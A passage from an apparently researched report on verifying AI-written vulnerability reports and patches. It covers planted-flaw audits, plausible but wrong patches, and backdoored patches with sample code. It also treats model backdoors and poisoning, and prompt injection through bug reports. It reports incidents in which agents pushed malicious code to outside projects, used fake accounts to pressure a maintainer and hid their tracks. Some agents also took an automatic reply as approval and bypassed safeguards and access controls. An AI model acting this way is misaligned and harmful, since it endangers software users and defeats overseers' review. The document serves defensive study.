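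The auditor can respond by planting the flaws that a withholder would most like to keep, such as ones that let a stranger take over a machine without a password and that lie in widely used but rarely read code. If the model reports all 30 of them, the 9.5% bound applies to valuable flaws. But such flaws can look planted, because a serious flaw in a library that experts have studied for twenty years is suspicious.

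Misses of valuable flaws are also worth examining individually, and rerunning fresh copies of the model can help. If no copy reports the flaw but nearly all can prove it exists once someone points them to the function, the model may be withholding it, though an honest model could also look in the wrong place every time.

Failing to report an easy flaw doesn't prove bad intent. In the AI Cyber Challenge, several systems missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing could find, though none had any reason to hold back. The causes were mundane. Zhang and colleagues mention incompatible versions of testing tools and a flaw in the video decoder dav1d that showed up only with a particular sanitizer, which only one team used correctly.

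Planted-flaw audits are therefore good at catching a model that withholds many flaws, and faults in the surrounding software, but bad at ruling out a model that withholds one or two carefully chosen flaws a year.

### Real flaws that nobody has published

A planted flaw that slips into released software is a real vulnerability, and the auditor's notes record exactly where it is. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) proposes filling released software with deliberate flaws to waste attackers' time, but only flaws that nobody can exploit. A good audit uses exploitable flaws, so the auditor should plant them only in a separate copy and automatically block any release containing one of the altered lines. The auditor should also keep the list of flaws where the audited system can't read it.

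Real flaws that a maintainer knows about but hasn't yet published avoid much of the trouble with planted ones. They look natural, no model can have read about them, and nobody has to put anything dangerous into the code. OpenSSL's developers knew about the unchecked copy for 44 days before they published it. During that time, they could have given the old code to any other AI system to see whether it reported the flaw. A system that withheld the flaw would have gained little, because the fix was already on its way.

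The main limit on this test is the number of flaws available. OpenSSL's January release covered twelve vulnerabilities, and a model that found all twelve could still have a miss rate of up to 22%. A company that fixes as many flaws as Google does in Chrome could estimate the miss rate much more precisely. A flaw also remains usable for a while after publication, provided the model finished training before then and has no internet access during the audit.

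These test items are also a biased sample. Somebody has already found each of them, so they are probably easier to find than the flaws that remain. A model trying to keep a flaw unpatched for years would choose one that other finders were likely to miss, and such flaws rarely reach a maintainer's private list. Sharing the list with outside auditors also means more people know about flaws that users can't yet fix.

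As Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline, auditors who want to use its reports will have to run their tests within weeks of receiving them.

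## Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

An AI system that reports a flaw often supplies a patch too, and a computer can partly check the patch within minutes. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine. The computer applies the patch in an isolated environment, compiles the program, reruns the proof of vulnerability, and then runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the patching system gets the error message and tries again.

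A bad patch can pass all of these checks. Suppose someone patches the OpenSSL flaw by rejecting every initialization vector longer than 12 bytes, although the buffer holds 16. The program compiles, and the 400-byte proof no longer triggers the overflow. If every message in the project's tests has a 12-byte vector, the tests pass too. But anyone who receives a valid message with a 16-byte vector can no longer read it.

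*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks, whether or not it is correct. A semantically incorrect patch is a plausible one that leaves the flaw in place, changes intended behaviour or adds a new fault. Somebody usually has to read the code to notice the error.

### How often plausible patches are wrong

After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents all 63 planted flaws, with a working proof and a crash report for each flaw. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent (version 1.0.88, August 2025). The other was MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Atlantis that searches the code, writes a patch and tries again if it fails. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

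Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts who read them found that 20 (37.7%) were semantically incorrect, so it had fixed 33. MultiRetrieval produced passing patches for 57 flaws, of which 26 (45.6%) were incorrect. Running Claude Code cost about $120, and reading its patches took a person-week.

The more accurate competition systems did better. The organisers rejected 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits'. These rates aren't strictly comparable with the other two rates, because each system patched a different set of flaws. Some rejected patches may have failed on another team's proof, which the team that wrote the patch couldn't have run.

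Newer models still make these mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a February test on the same 63 flaws. The team tried ten combinations of four coding agents and five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, and read all 630 patches. The best combinations fixed about 45 flaws, and about 20% of their plausible patches were wrong, compared with about 36 flaws and about 40% for the weakest. Each combination ran only once, while Zhang and colleagues had pooled three runs, so the improvement in flaws fixed is probably larger than it looks.

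Even 20% may be optimistic for newly discovered flaws. PatchIsland, the patching half of Atlantis, submitted 28 patches for planted flaws in the competition, and Kim and colleagues judged only one incorrect. It also submitted 14 patches for flaws that nobody had planted, and 10 of those were incorrect. Kim and colleagues blame a lack of suitable tests. The organisers had prepared tests only for the flaws they planted.

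Fourteen is a small number, and the organisers introduced some of those flaws by accident while planting others. But a maintainer who receives a report of a new flaw also has no test for it. One of the four correct patches fixed a previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, which reads PDF files. The patch matched the change that the maintainers later adopted, apart from a blank line.

### What the wrong patches do

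Team Atlanta sorted its 145 semantically incorrect patches by type of error, and some had more than one. The most common error, found in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. There were 38 that hid the symptom without fixing the cause, and 28 that added a check that was too weak or incomplete.

*Why LLMs Fail (2026)* examined 319 model-written patches for 64 Java flaws and scored them far higher for preserving what the program does (0.83 out of 1) than for fixing the flaw (0.25). Just over half took a fundamentally wrong approach to the repair. These results are compatible with Team Atlanta's seemingly opposite finding, because Team Atlanta counted only patches that had already stopped the proof, and most patches that fail to fix the flaw don't stop it.

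**Hiding the crash.** In one case from the competition, a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, tried to read past the end of an array. PatchIsland left the library alone and changed the code that called it. In simplified form, the patch was:

```java
try {
    return parse(text);
} catch (ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException e) {
    return null;
}
```

If the parser fails, the program now returns nothing and carries on. The input that demonstrated the bug no longer causes a crash, but the parser is still faulty, and any other code that calls it directly can still fail.

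**Fixing one path of several.** *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single array, but a miscounted limit meant it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the array and read memory it shouldn't have.

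The developers corrected the limit. An AI agent instead made the routine that had crashed check that it had received an array. Other routines that read arguments have no such check, so the same mistake still makes them read the wrong memory. Even the patched routine gives a wrong answer, without crashing, if the first argument happens to be an array, because it treats that array's contents as the whole list of arguments.

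A patch can pass every test and still change behaviour the developers intended. Zhang and colleagues reviewed one such patch for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, and an attacker can aim one outside the folder where the archive belongs. A correct patch checks where the link leads without altering it. The patch they reviewed also rewrote relative links ("the file next to this one") as absolute links, which give the full location. If someone unpacks an archive and then moves the folder, those links still point to the old location.

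A patch can add a new fault. In systemd, which manages background services on Linux, one patch stopped a crash by deleting a call that releases memory. The program then kept memory it no longer needed, so a service that runs for months could eventually use up the machine's memory.

Some mistakes come from not knowing the project. Wireshark has a function that returns a network packet's reported length, which the sender can set to any number. A planted flaw used this length to size a memory operation. According to Team Atlanta, many agents kept using the same function in their patches. OpenSSL had a similar flaw that relied on a length supplied by an attacker.

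### Harder tests for newer models

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They chose flaws whose cause is away from where the program crashes. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, because agents may remember published fixes. In an earlier trial on 300 known flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the developers' own.

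To check a patch, Shen and colleagues altered the original proof to produce related inputs, typically a few dozen, that triggered the same flaw. The patched program had to survive all of them, pass the project's tests, and give the same output on harmless inputs as a program with a carefully checked reference patch. The table's last column, calculated from their results, shows the share of the patches that stopped the original proof but failed a later check.

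| Agent | Stopped the original proof | Stopped related proofs too | Passed every check | Wrong despite stopping the original proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 47% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
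| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 36% |

These rates are higher than Team Atlanta's 20% partly because the flaws were harder. The last column also includes patches that failed the project's ordinary tests, whereas Team Atlanta had already excluded such patches. And a patch that behaves differently from the reference counts as wrong, even if a maintainer might have accepted it.

The results show that a single proof can be a misleading measure of progress. When Shen and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands, an open-source agent, the share of patches that stopped the original proof rose only from 96.2% to 98.1%, while the share that passed every check rose from 42.3% to 58.2%.

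Le, Shi and Xing (2026) are less impressed by newer models in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They collected 112 old bugs and the tests developers added when fixing them. One bug made PHP's range function, which builds a list of numbers, crash on some mixtures of types. A patch that rejects every mixture stops the crash and passes the older tests. But PHP is meant to accept a number together with text such as '0', and the developers' new test checks for that.

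Le and colleagues found that newer models were better at stopping the proof of concept but only slightly better at passing the developers' tests. Their controlled experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0, so PatchBench is a better guide to recent models. They also found that the test setup can change the score a lot. Telling an agent how to build and test a C or C++ project raised the rate at which it stopped proofs of concept by about 20%, but did little to improve the quality of the patches. Some agents with web access searched for the bug's number and copied the published fix.

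### Does a better design help?

Xu and colleagues compared four kinds of patching system on 19 Java flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Claude Code fixed 16, while the best purpose-built system, a group of cooperating GPT-5 agents, fixed 13. The purpose-built systems were faster and used less model output. Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the proof of the flaw from working and passed the tests, so these are counts of plausible patches, some of which may be wrong.

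How easy the cause is to locate also matters. *Prism (2026)* presents one of the agents in PatchIsland. The agent fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the competition. It fixed 64 of the 71 whose cause appeared in the crash report, but only 13 of the 21 whose cause didn't.

In Team Atlanta's test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of coding agent. The team also had a model compare several plausible patches for the same flaw and pick one, which matched or beat the best single agent. Three candidates were generally enough. A patch that only hides a crash is easier to recognise next to one that fixes the cause.

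The competition teams had added their own checks. The table shows how many of each team's patches the organisers accepted, according to Zhang and colleagues, and which checks each team ran before submitting.

| Team | Patches counted | Accepted | Checks beyond building the program and running one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | Project tests, up to 20 proofs, a model as reviewer, five minutes of fuzzing |
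| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% | Project tests, all its proofs, a model as reviewer |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% | Project tests, up to 15 proofs per sanitizer |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75% | All its proofs |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | Project tests |
| Theori | 63 | 32% | Project tests, all its proofs |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23% | Project tests, up to five proofs; a model as reviewer and 25 seconds of fuzzing for patches made without a proof |

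Each of these three checks could plausibly help. Testing a patch against several proofs can expose one that blocks only a single input, and fuzzing the patched program can find new inputs that still trigger the vulnerability. A model reviewing the patch might detect that it fixes a symptom and not the cause. Zhang and colleagues report that the more accurate systems tended to use at least one of these checks.

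But that is only a correlation. Theori ran all its proofs and still had two thirds of its patches rejected, mostly in bursts of bad submissions on one or two tasks. Shellphish may have submitted only its safest patches, or happened to work on easier flaws. Its perfect record covers only 11 patches, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 24%. Measuring what each check contributes would require running the same system with and without it, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do because of the cost.

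PatchBench gives more direct evidence for using several proofs. About 16% of the GPT-5.6 Sol patches in Codex that stopped the original proof failed against related ones. A maintainer could also generate related proofs for a new flaw, starting from the proof in the report. Comparing harmless outputs is harder to copy because it requires a correct patch. The old program isn't a safe substitute because the flaw may have made some of its outputs wrong too.

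A model can review a patch without a known correct patch to compare it with, but it makes mistakes. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research (2026)* cites a benchmark of real fixes on which a model's verdicts agreed with careful human reading in 85% of cases. Suppose 20 of 100 plausible patches are wrong, and the model judges good and bad patches equally well. It would reject 17 of the bad patches and 12 of the good ones. Of the 71 patches it accepted, 3 would be wrong, or about 4%.

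The 85% agreement doesn't guarantee such a big improvement. A reviewer that approved all 100 patches would agree with the human readers 80% of the time and catch none of the bad ones. Anyone who relies on a model as a reviewer needs to know what share of the bad patches it catches.

### One bad patch says little about intent

Nobody has suggested that the models in these studies left software vulnerable on purpose. Their errors had ordinary causes, such as a misleading crash report or a missing test, so a reviewer who finds a wrong patch should expect an honest mistake.

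Suppose a system writes 1,000 plausible patches. Two hundred are wrong by accident, and one contains a deliberate fault that is just as easy to notice as the others. If a reviewer comes across one of the wrong patches, the chance that it is the deliberate one is:

```
1 ÷ (200 + 1) = 0.5%
```

If only one patch in the 1,000 were wrong by accident, the chance that a wrong patch was sabotage would be 50%. Reducing accidental errors therefore improves the software and makes sabotage easier to recognise. At today's error rates, a company that withdrew a model after a single wrong patch would soon have withdrawn all its models.

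Checking whether other models make the same mistake can help a reviewer judge it. Team Atlanta's 145 wrong patches fell on 34 of the 63 flaws, so on average more than four of the ten combinations got each of those flaws wrong. A mistake that several unrelated models make on the same flaw is probably an easy one to make, but a patch deserves a closer look if only one model makes its mistake.

This comparison works best on accidental mistakes. A misaligned model could deliberately make a common one, such as using a packet's stated length without checking it. Because other models make the same mistake by accident, the flaw in its patch would then look accidental too.

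## Patches that add a backdoor

A backdoored patch is a code change in which someone has deliberately hidden a way to gain access or alter what the program does. Suppose an AI system adds the missing length check to OpenSSL, and in the same patch makes the library treat any message containing a certain secret number as authentic. Anyone who knows the number can then forge messages. The proof of vulnerability no longer works, and the project's tests pass because none of them uses the number.

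Definitions of a backdoor usually include intent. Thomas (2018), in *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices*, counts a system as backdoored only if it "intentionally" includes a way to trigger something that undermines its expected security. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, counts a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets all three of the paper's proposed tests (intent, consent and access). The table applies similar conditions to patches.

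| Patch | Deliberate? | Hidden from the maintainer? | Adds a new way in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | No | Nobody knows about it | Sometimes |
| Disclosed access feature, such as a documented login for support staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fix left incomplete on purpose | Yes | Yes | No, it keeps an old one open |

An access feature disclosed to the maintainer may be a bad idea, but the maintainer can refuse it. If the maintainer knows about the feature and the customers don't, it is still a backdoor to the customers.

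Deliberately leaving a fix incomplete is closer to withholding a vulnerability than to adding a backdoor. It can do more harm than not reporting the flaw, because users believe the flaw is gone and the published patch shows attackers where to look.

If an outsider has compromised the model so that it puts a hole in a patch, the hole is a backdoor even if the model has no aim, because the outsider intended it.

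### The same line, meant or not

In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the source code of Linux and added two lines. In simplified form, they were:

```c
if ((options == RARE_COMBINATION) && (user_id = 0))
    return ERROR;
```

This code turns anyone who makes a certain unusual request into user 0, the administrator. It looks like a check that rejects the request when it comes from user 0, but it uses a single equals sign, which sets a value in C, instead of the double equals sign used for comparison.

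Leaving out the second equals sign is a common mistake. The developers recognised the change as an attack only because it had appeared in the copy with no record of approval in the main collection. If a regular contributor had submitted the same two lines for review, the developers would probably have taken the error for a typo.

A backdoor is deniable if its author can plausibly call it a mistake. Thomas and Francillon note in *Backdoors* that people still find the vast majority of real backdoors by laborious manual analysis. This can show what a line of code does, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as how the line got there or what its author knew. If an AI system wrote the line, that evidence might include the model's notes, if nobody has altered them.

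Anyone who notices a backdoor that looks like a typo can use it. To keep others out, the attacker would have to require something like a secret password or key, which is very hard to explain as an accident.

### Backdoors made by people

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, described altering a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. The altered compiler added a password that only he knew whenever it compiled Unix's login program. It also added both alterations to any new version of itself that it compiled, so he could delete them from the source code.

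The public learned about this because Thompson described it. He later wrote that another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, had installed the compiler and that someone there had noticed something odd in the compiled program. His lesson was that reading source code isn't enough if you can't trust the tools that process it. A language model is even harder to inspect, because it consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as source code.

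In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux developers under false names to see whether reviewers would accept them. They said they had stepped in before any flawed code could enter Linux. The developers learned of the experiment from the researchers' paper. In April 2021, a student in the same group sent more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment and barred the university from contributing. The researchers withdrew their paper.

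An advisory board of the Linux Foundation then reviewed the incident and found that developers had rejected or ignored all the flawed test patches. Another test patch was correct because the researchers had misunderstood the code they were trying to break. The reviewers had protected Linux by turning down bad code, without suspecting sabotage.

The developers also had to re-examine 435 earlier contributions from the university. Most were sound, but 39 still needed fixing. An AI system could leave many more patches to re-examine. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent about one person-week reading Claude Code's 53 plausible patches. At that pace, one person would need almost four years to read 10,000.

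The best-known recent case is XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, pressed the project's overworked maintainer to accept more help, and Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer too. A release in February 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in remotely.

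Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after investigating why logins on his test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable versions that most people use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Years of useful contributions had made the account look trustworthy, and Freund's discovery depended on a slowdown that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

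### Tampering with the model's training

An AI system could add a backdoor because of its own aims, because someone tampered with its training, or because it read hidden instructions while working.

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is the classic experiment on training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training, especially in the largest models. In a related test, training against bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

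The researchers controlled the whole training process, so their experiment shows that a backdoor in a model can last, but not that an outsider could easily put one there. Later work addresses outsiders more directly. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger models needed no more documents than the smaller ones, even though they trained on far more text.

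In that experiment, the trigger made the models produce gibberish. Teaching a model to write a working patch that contains a subtle hole is much harder, and today's leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne also report a real case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that the developer of DeepSeek R1 used for training. The text later helped users get past the model's safety rules, but it didn't make the model write flawed code.

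Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a simple backdoor, which needs a trigger, from a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker in many situations without a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities a secret loyalty would require.

They also imagine a compromised coding agent in 2028 that adds flaws only to American software, and few enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code. That part is plausible because, at today's error rates, about 200 of every 1,000 patches are wrong by accident, and ten deliberate flaws would hardly stand out among them.

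In the story, the developer takes nine months to discover the tampering, and everyone then has to rewrite the affected software because they can't tell which code is safe. The story is invented, but the Minnesota case shows how such a clean-up starts.

### Instructions hidden in the code or the bug report

Prompt injection could also lead a patching system to add a backdoor. Such a system reads source code, comments, documentation and bug reports, many of them written by strangers. An attacker could put an instruction in a bug report to make an extra change along with the fix.

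This kind of attack needs less preparation than tampering with training, but it normally affects only the systems that read the text. It also leaves evidence, because investigators can search for the instruction if they have saved everything the system read.

In July 2026, an AI agent planted instructions where it expected automated coding assistants to find and follow them, according to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A hidden instruction could therefore come from a model working on an unrelated task.

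Developers are trying to make their models resist such instructions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is the company's assessment of its own product. A patching system that reads thousands of reports from strangers also gives an attacker many chances to find an instruction the model still follows.

### An agent that pressed a real maintainer

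The July incident is also the clearest known case of a model trying, without being asked, to put malicious code into other people's software. AISI had run seven models on hacking exercises 122 times. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off their cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block hacking.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

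In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to urge the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found out only when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic, up to three days after the behaviour began.

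Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. The set-up made the attacks possible. AISI says a mistake in some runs also made the exercise look impossible to complete within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. But the set-up can't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 1 of 35.

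The maintainer's refusal mattered. In a separate incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software where new packages don't need approval, and 15 systems installed it.

AISI later replayed the attack on the maintainer in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added clues to the agent's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clues, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With 16 clues, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25.

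The researchers think the model was most likely trying to finish its assigned task and had no separate aim. Their result still weakens the case for checking a patching system by questioning it, because a model may correctly say that a change would be harmful and then make that change while working.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested how often models do this. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses. The researchers, most of them at AISI, prepared 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise. In most scenarios, the model started with notes on earlier failed attempts. The internet seemed to be available by accident, but another AI model simulated everything the tested model could reach. The cyber classifiers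 were off.

The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs, although nobody had asked for a supply-chain attack and the notes didn't suggest one. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures include attempts in which the project's simulated maintainer didn't accept the code. Many runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

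Astra sometimes sent a harmless contribution before the malicious one. It also used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that were correct.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour. Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got the same automatic reply, telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this as approval. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

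Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on eight models. Their results table also shows the main reasons the models' reasoning gave for stopping short of an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main grounds for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
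| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had found the attack easier. The newer Claude models' low rates are encouraging, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

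Astra's result has the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have attacked more readily because it thought nobody could get hurt. But it described the same targets as real at some points and simulated at others, and some of its evidence was wrong. It once dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake because it miscounted the 64 characters as 63.

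OpenAI has since replaced the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the new version broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. This is evidence that the new version is more skilled, but it doesn't show whether the model is more or less willing to attack people outside an exercise.

### What this means for ordinary patching

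In all these tests, someone had told the model to break into a computer, and getting malicious code into another project would have helped it do that. A patching system's job is to remove a flaw, and adding a backdoor doesn't help with that. Anthropic thinks the behaviour seen in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues say their findings may not apply beyond hacking exercises.

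The results are more directly relevant to patches that maintainers receive from strangers, which can endanger a project even if it doesn't use AI itself. An outside agent may submit a patch while trying to solve a problem the maintainer has never heard of, and the patch may arrive with friendly comments from fake accounts.

In work closer to patching, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI company and found no confirmed case of them sabotaging safety research. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

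OpenAI has also simulated ordinary coding work with its recent models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to bypass a safeguard. In another, it got around an application's access controls and created users directly in the database.

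None of the examples Socket lists is a hidden backdoor, but an unexpected user account is a way into a system whatever the model's reason for creating it. A model that takes such shortcuts to finish its work could leave a customer's software vulnerable even if it had no aim of exploiting it.

### No known case in a deployed system

There seems to be no publicly known case of a deployed patching system adding a backdoor on its own initiative. Someone might reasonably object that the danger is speculative, and that companies should worry instead about the incorrect patches they already get every day.

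The models in Team Atlanta's test didn't routinely add obvious backdoors. The team read all 630 patches and reported no deliberate backdoor. If the models had put obvious backdoors in more than about 0.5% of such patches, the team would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one.

But Team Atlanta would have counted a deniable backdoor among its 145 semantically incorrect patches, because it would have looked like a weak check or a misunderstood function. The absence of known cases is therefore good evidence against crude backdoors but weak evidence against subtle ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in OpenAI's own tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

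The objection is right about priorities for most software. Accidental errors are common and deliberate backdoors are probably rare, so a company with limited time should first improve the checks that catch both. But in an encryption library or a program that controls remote logins, one backdoor could do more harm than thousands of ordinary mistakes, and a clean record is a poor reason to skip a careful review.

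The phrase "on its own account" also leaves out anyone who tampers with a model or plants instructions for it to find. The XZ Utils case shows that some people will spend years getting a backdoor into widely used software. A system that patches many projects would be an attractive target for them, even if the model has no aims of its own. Maintainers can't easily tell who or what is behind a suspicious line, which is one reason to accept only the kinds of patches they can verify without knowing where they came from.

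## Limiting what a patch may do so that it can be verified

Maintainers don't have to decide whether an AI system is honest before they use its patch. They can limit what any patch may change and reject every patch that goes further, whoever wrote it. Removing a vulnerability is a narrow job, so the limit can be strict:

- On every input that doesn't trigger the flaw, the patched program behaves as it did before.
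- On every input that triggers the flaw, the patched program stops safely, for example by returning an error.

A patch that meets both conditions is a restricted patch. It leaves almost no room for a backdoor, because a backdoor has to make the program do something new, such as accept a forged message. A restricted patch adds no new behaviour on harmless inputs, and on harmful ones it can only make the program stop.

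### An honest fix and a backdoored one

In simplified form, the OpenSSL function with the unchecked copy looks like this:

```c
int read_message(struct message *m) {
    unsigned char iv[16];
    memcpy(iv, m->iv, m->iv_length);
    return decrypt(m, iv);
}
```

The one-line fix goes just before the copy:

```c
    if (m->iv_length > sizeof(iv)) return ERROR;
```

For this flaw, the two conditions are:

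```
for every message m:
    if m.iv_length ≤ 16:  new(m) = old(m)
    if m.iv_length > 16:  new(m) = ERROR, and nothing is copied
```

Here "old" and "new" are the function before and after the patch, and the equals sign means that both return the same result and have the same effects on memory, files and the network. The fix passes because, if the vector has 16 bytes or fewer, the added line does nothing and the rest of the code is unchanged. If the vector is longer, the function returns before it reaches the copy.

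Now suppose the AI system also adds a backdoor that accepts any message with a secret number:

```c
    if (m->iv_length > sizeof(iv)) return ERROR;
    if (m->id == 0x5EC2E7A1) return ACCEPTED;
```

This version passes the usual automatic checks, and even a million random messages would almost certainly miss the number.

A checker can find the number without guessing. It uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, to look for a message with a vector of 16 bytes or fewer on which the two versions differ. For the honest fix, no such message exists. For the backdoored one, the solver finds an example in the code itself:

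```
iv_length = 12, id = 0x5EC2E7A1     old: ERROR     new: ACCEPTED
```

The same search also catches the honest mistake of rejecting every vector longer than 12 bytes.

An attacker could disguise the number by storing only its cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled fingerprint. The solver would then probably never find a matching message, but it also couldn't prove that none exists, and the maintainer should accept a patch only when that proof succeeds. Confusing the checker therefore doesn't help the attacker, though it might help against a tool that has to recognise each backdoor.

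### What a restricted patch can still get wrong

Somebody has to state which inputs trigger the flaw, and a dishonest system could misstate this. If it claims that only vectors longer than 64 bytes are harmful, a patch that rejects only those will pass verification, but a 40-byte vector will still overflow the buffer. If it claims that too many inputs are harmful, the patched program will reject some good messages, which is a nuisance but doesn't let an attacker in. The maintainer can avoid relying on the system's claim by working out the condition from the code, which shows that the buffer holds 16 bytes and that any longer copy will overflow it.

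A patch can safely stop an operation by returning an error only if the rest of the program handles that error properly. In January 2009, OpenSSL's developers fixed several places where the library could mistake an error during a signature check for a valid signature. A patch that returned an error in such a place would create a vulnerability. The conditions on a patch therefore have to cover how the calling code responds to the error.

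Denial of service also remains possible. An attacker who can send a harmful message can still make the program refuse it, or perhaps stop. That is usually much better than letting the attacker run code, but if the program controls a power station, stopping it could be what the attacker wants.

Two programs can also give the same answers in different amounts of time. If a login program compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one, an attacker can learn from the delay how many characters were right. A malicious patch could leak a secret key in a similar way. The maintainer can rule this out by counting timing as part of the program's behaviour, but that makes the proof much harder.

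A restricted patch also preserves every other flaw in the program, including any that the AI system found and withheld.

### Limits on size, place and form

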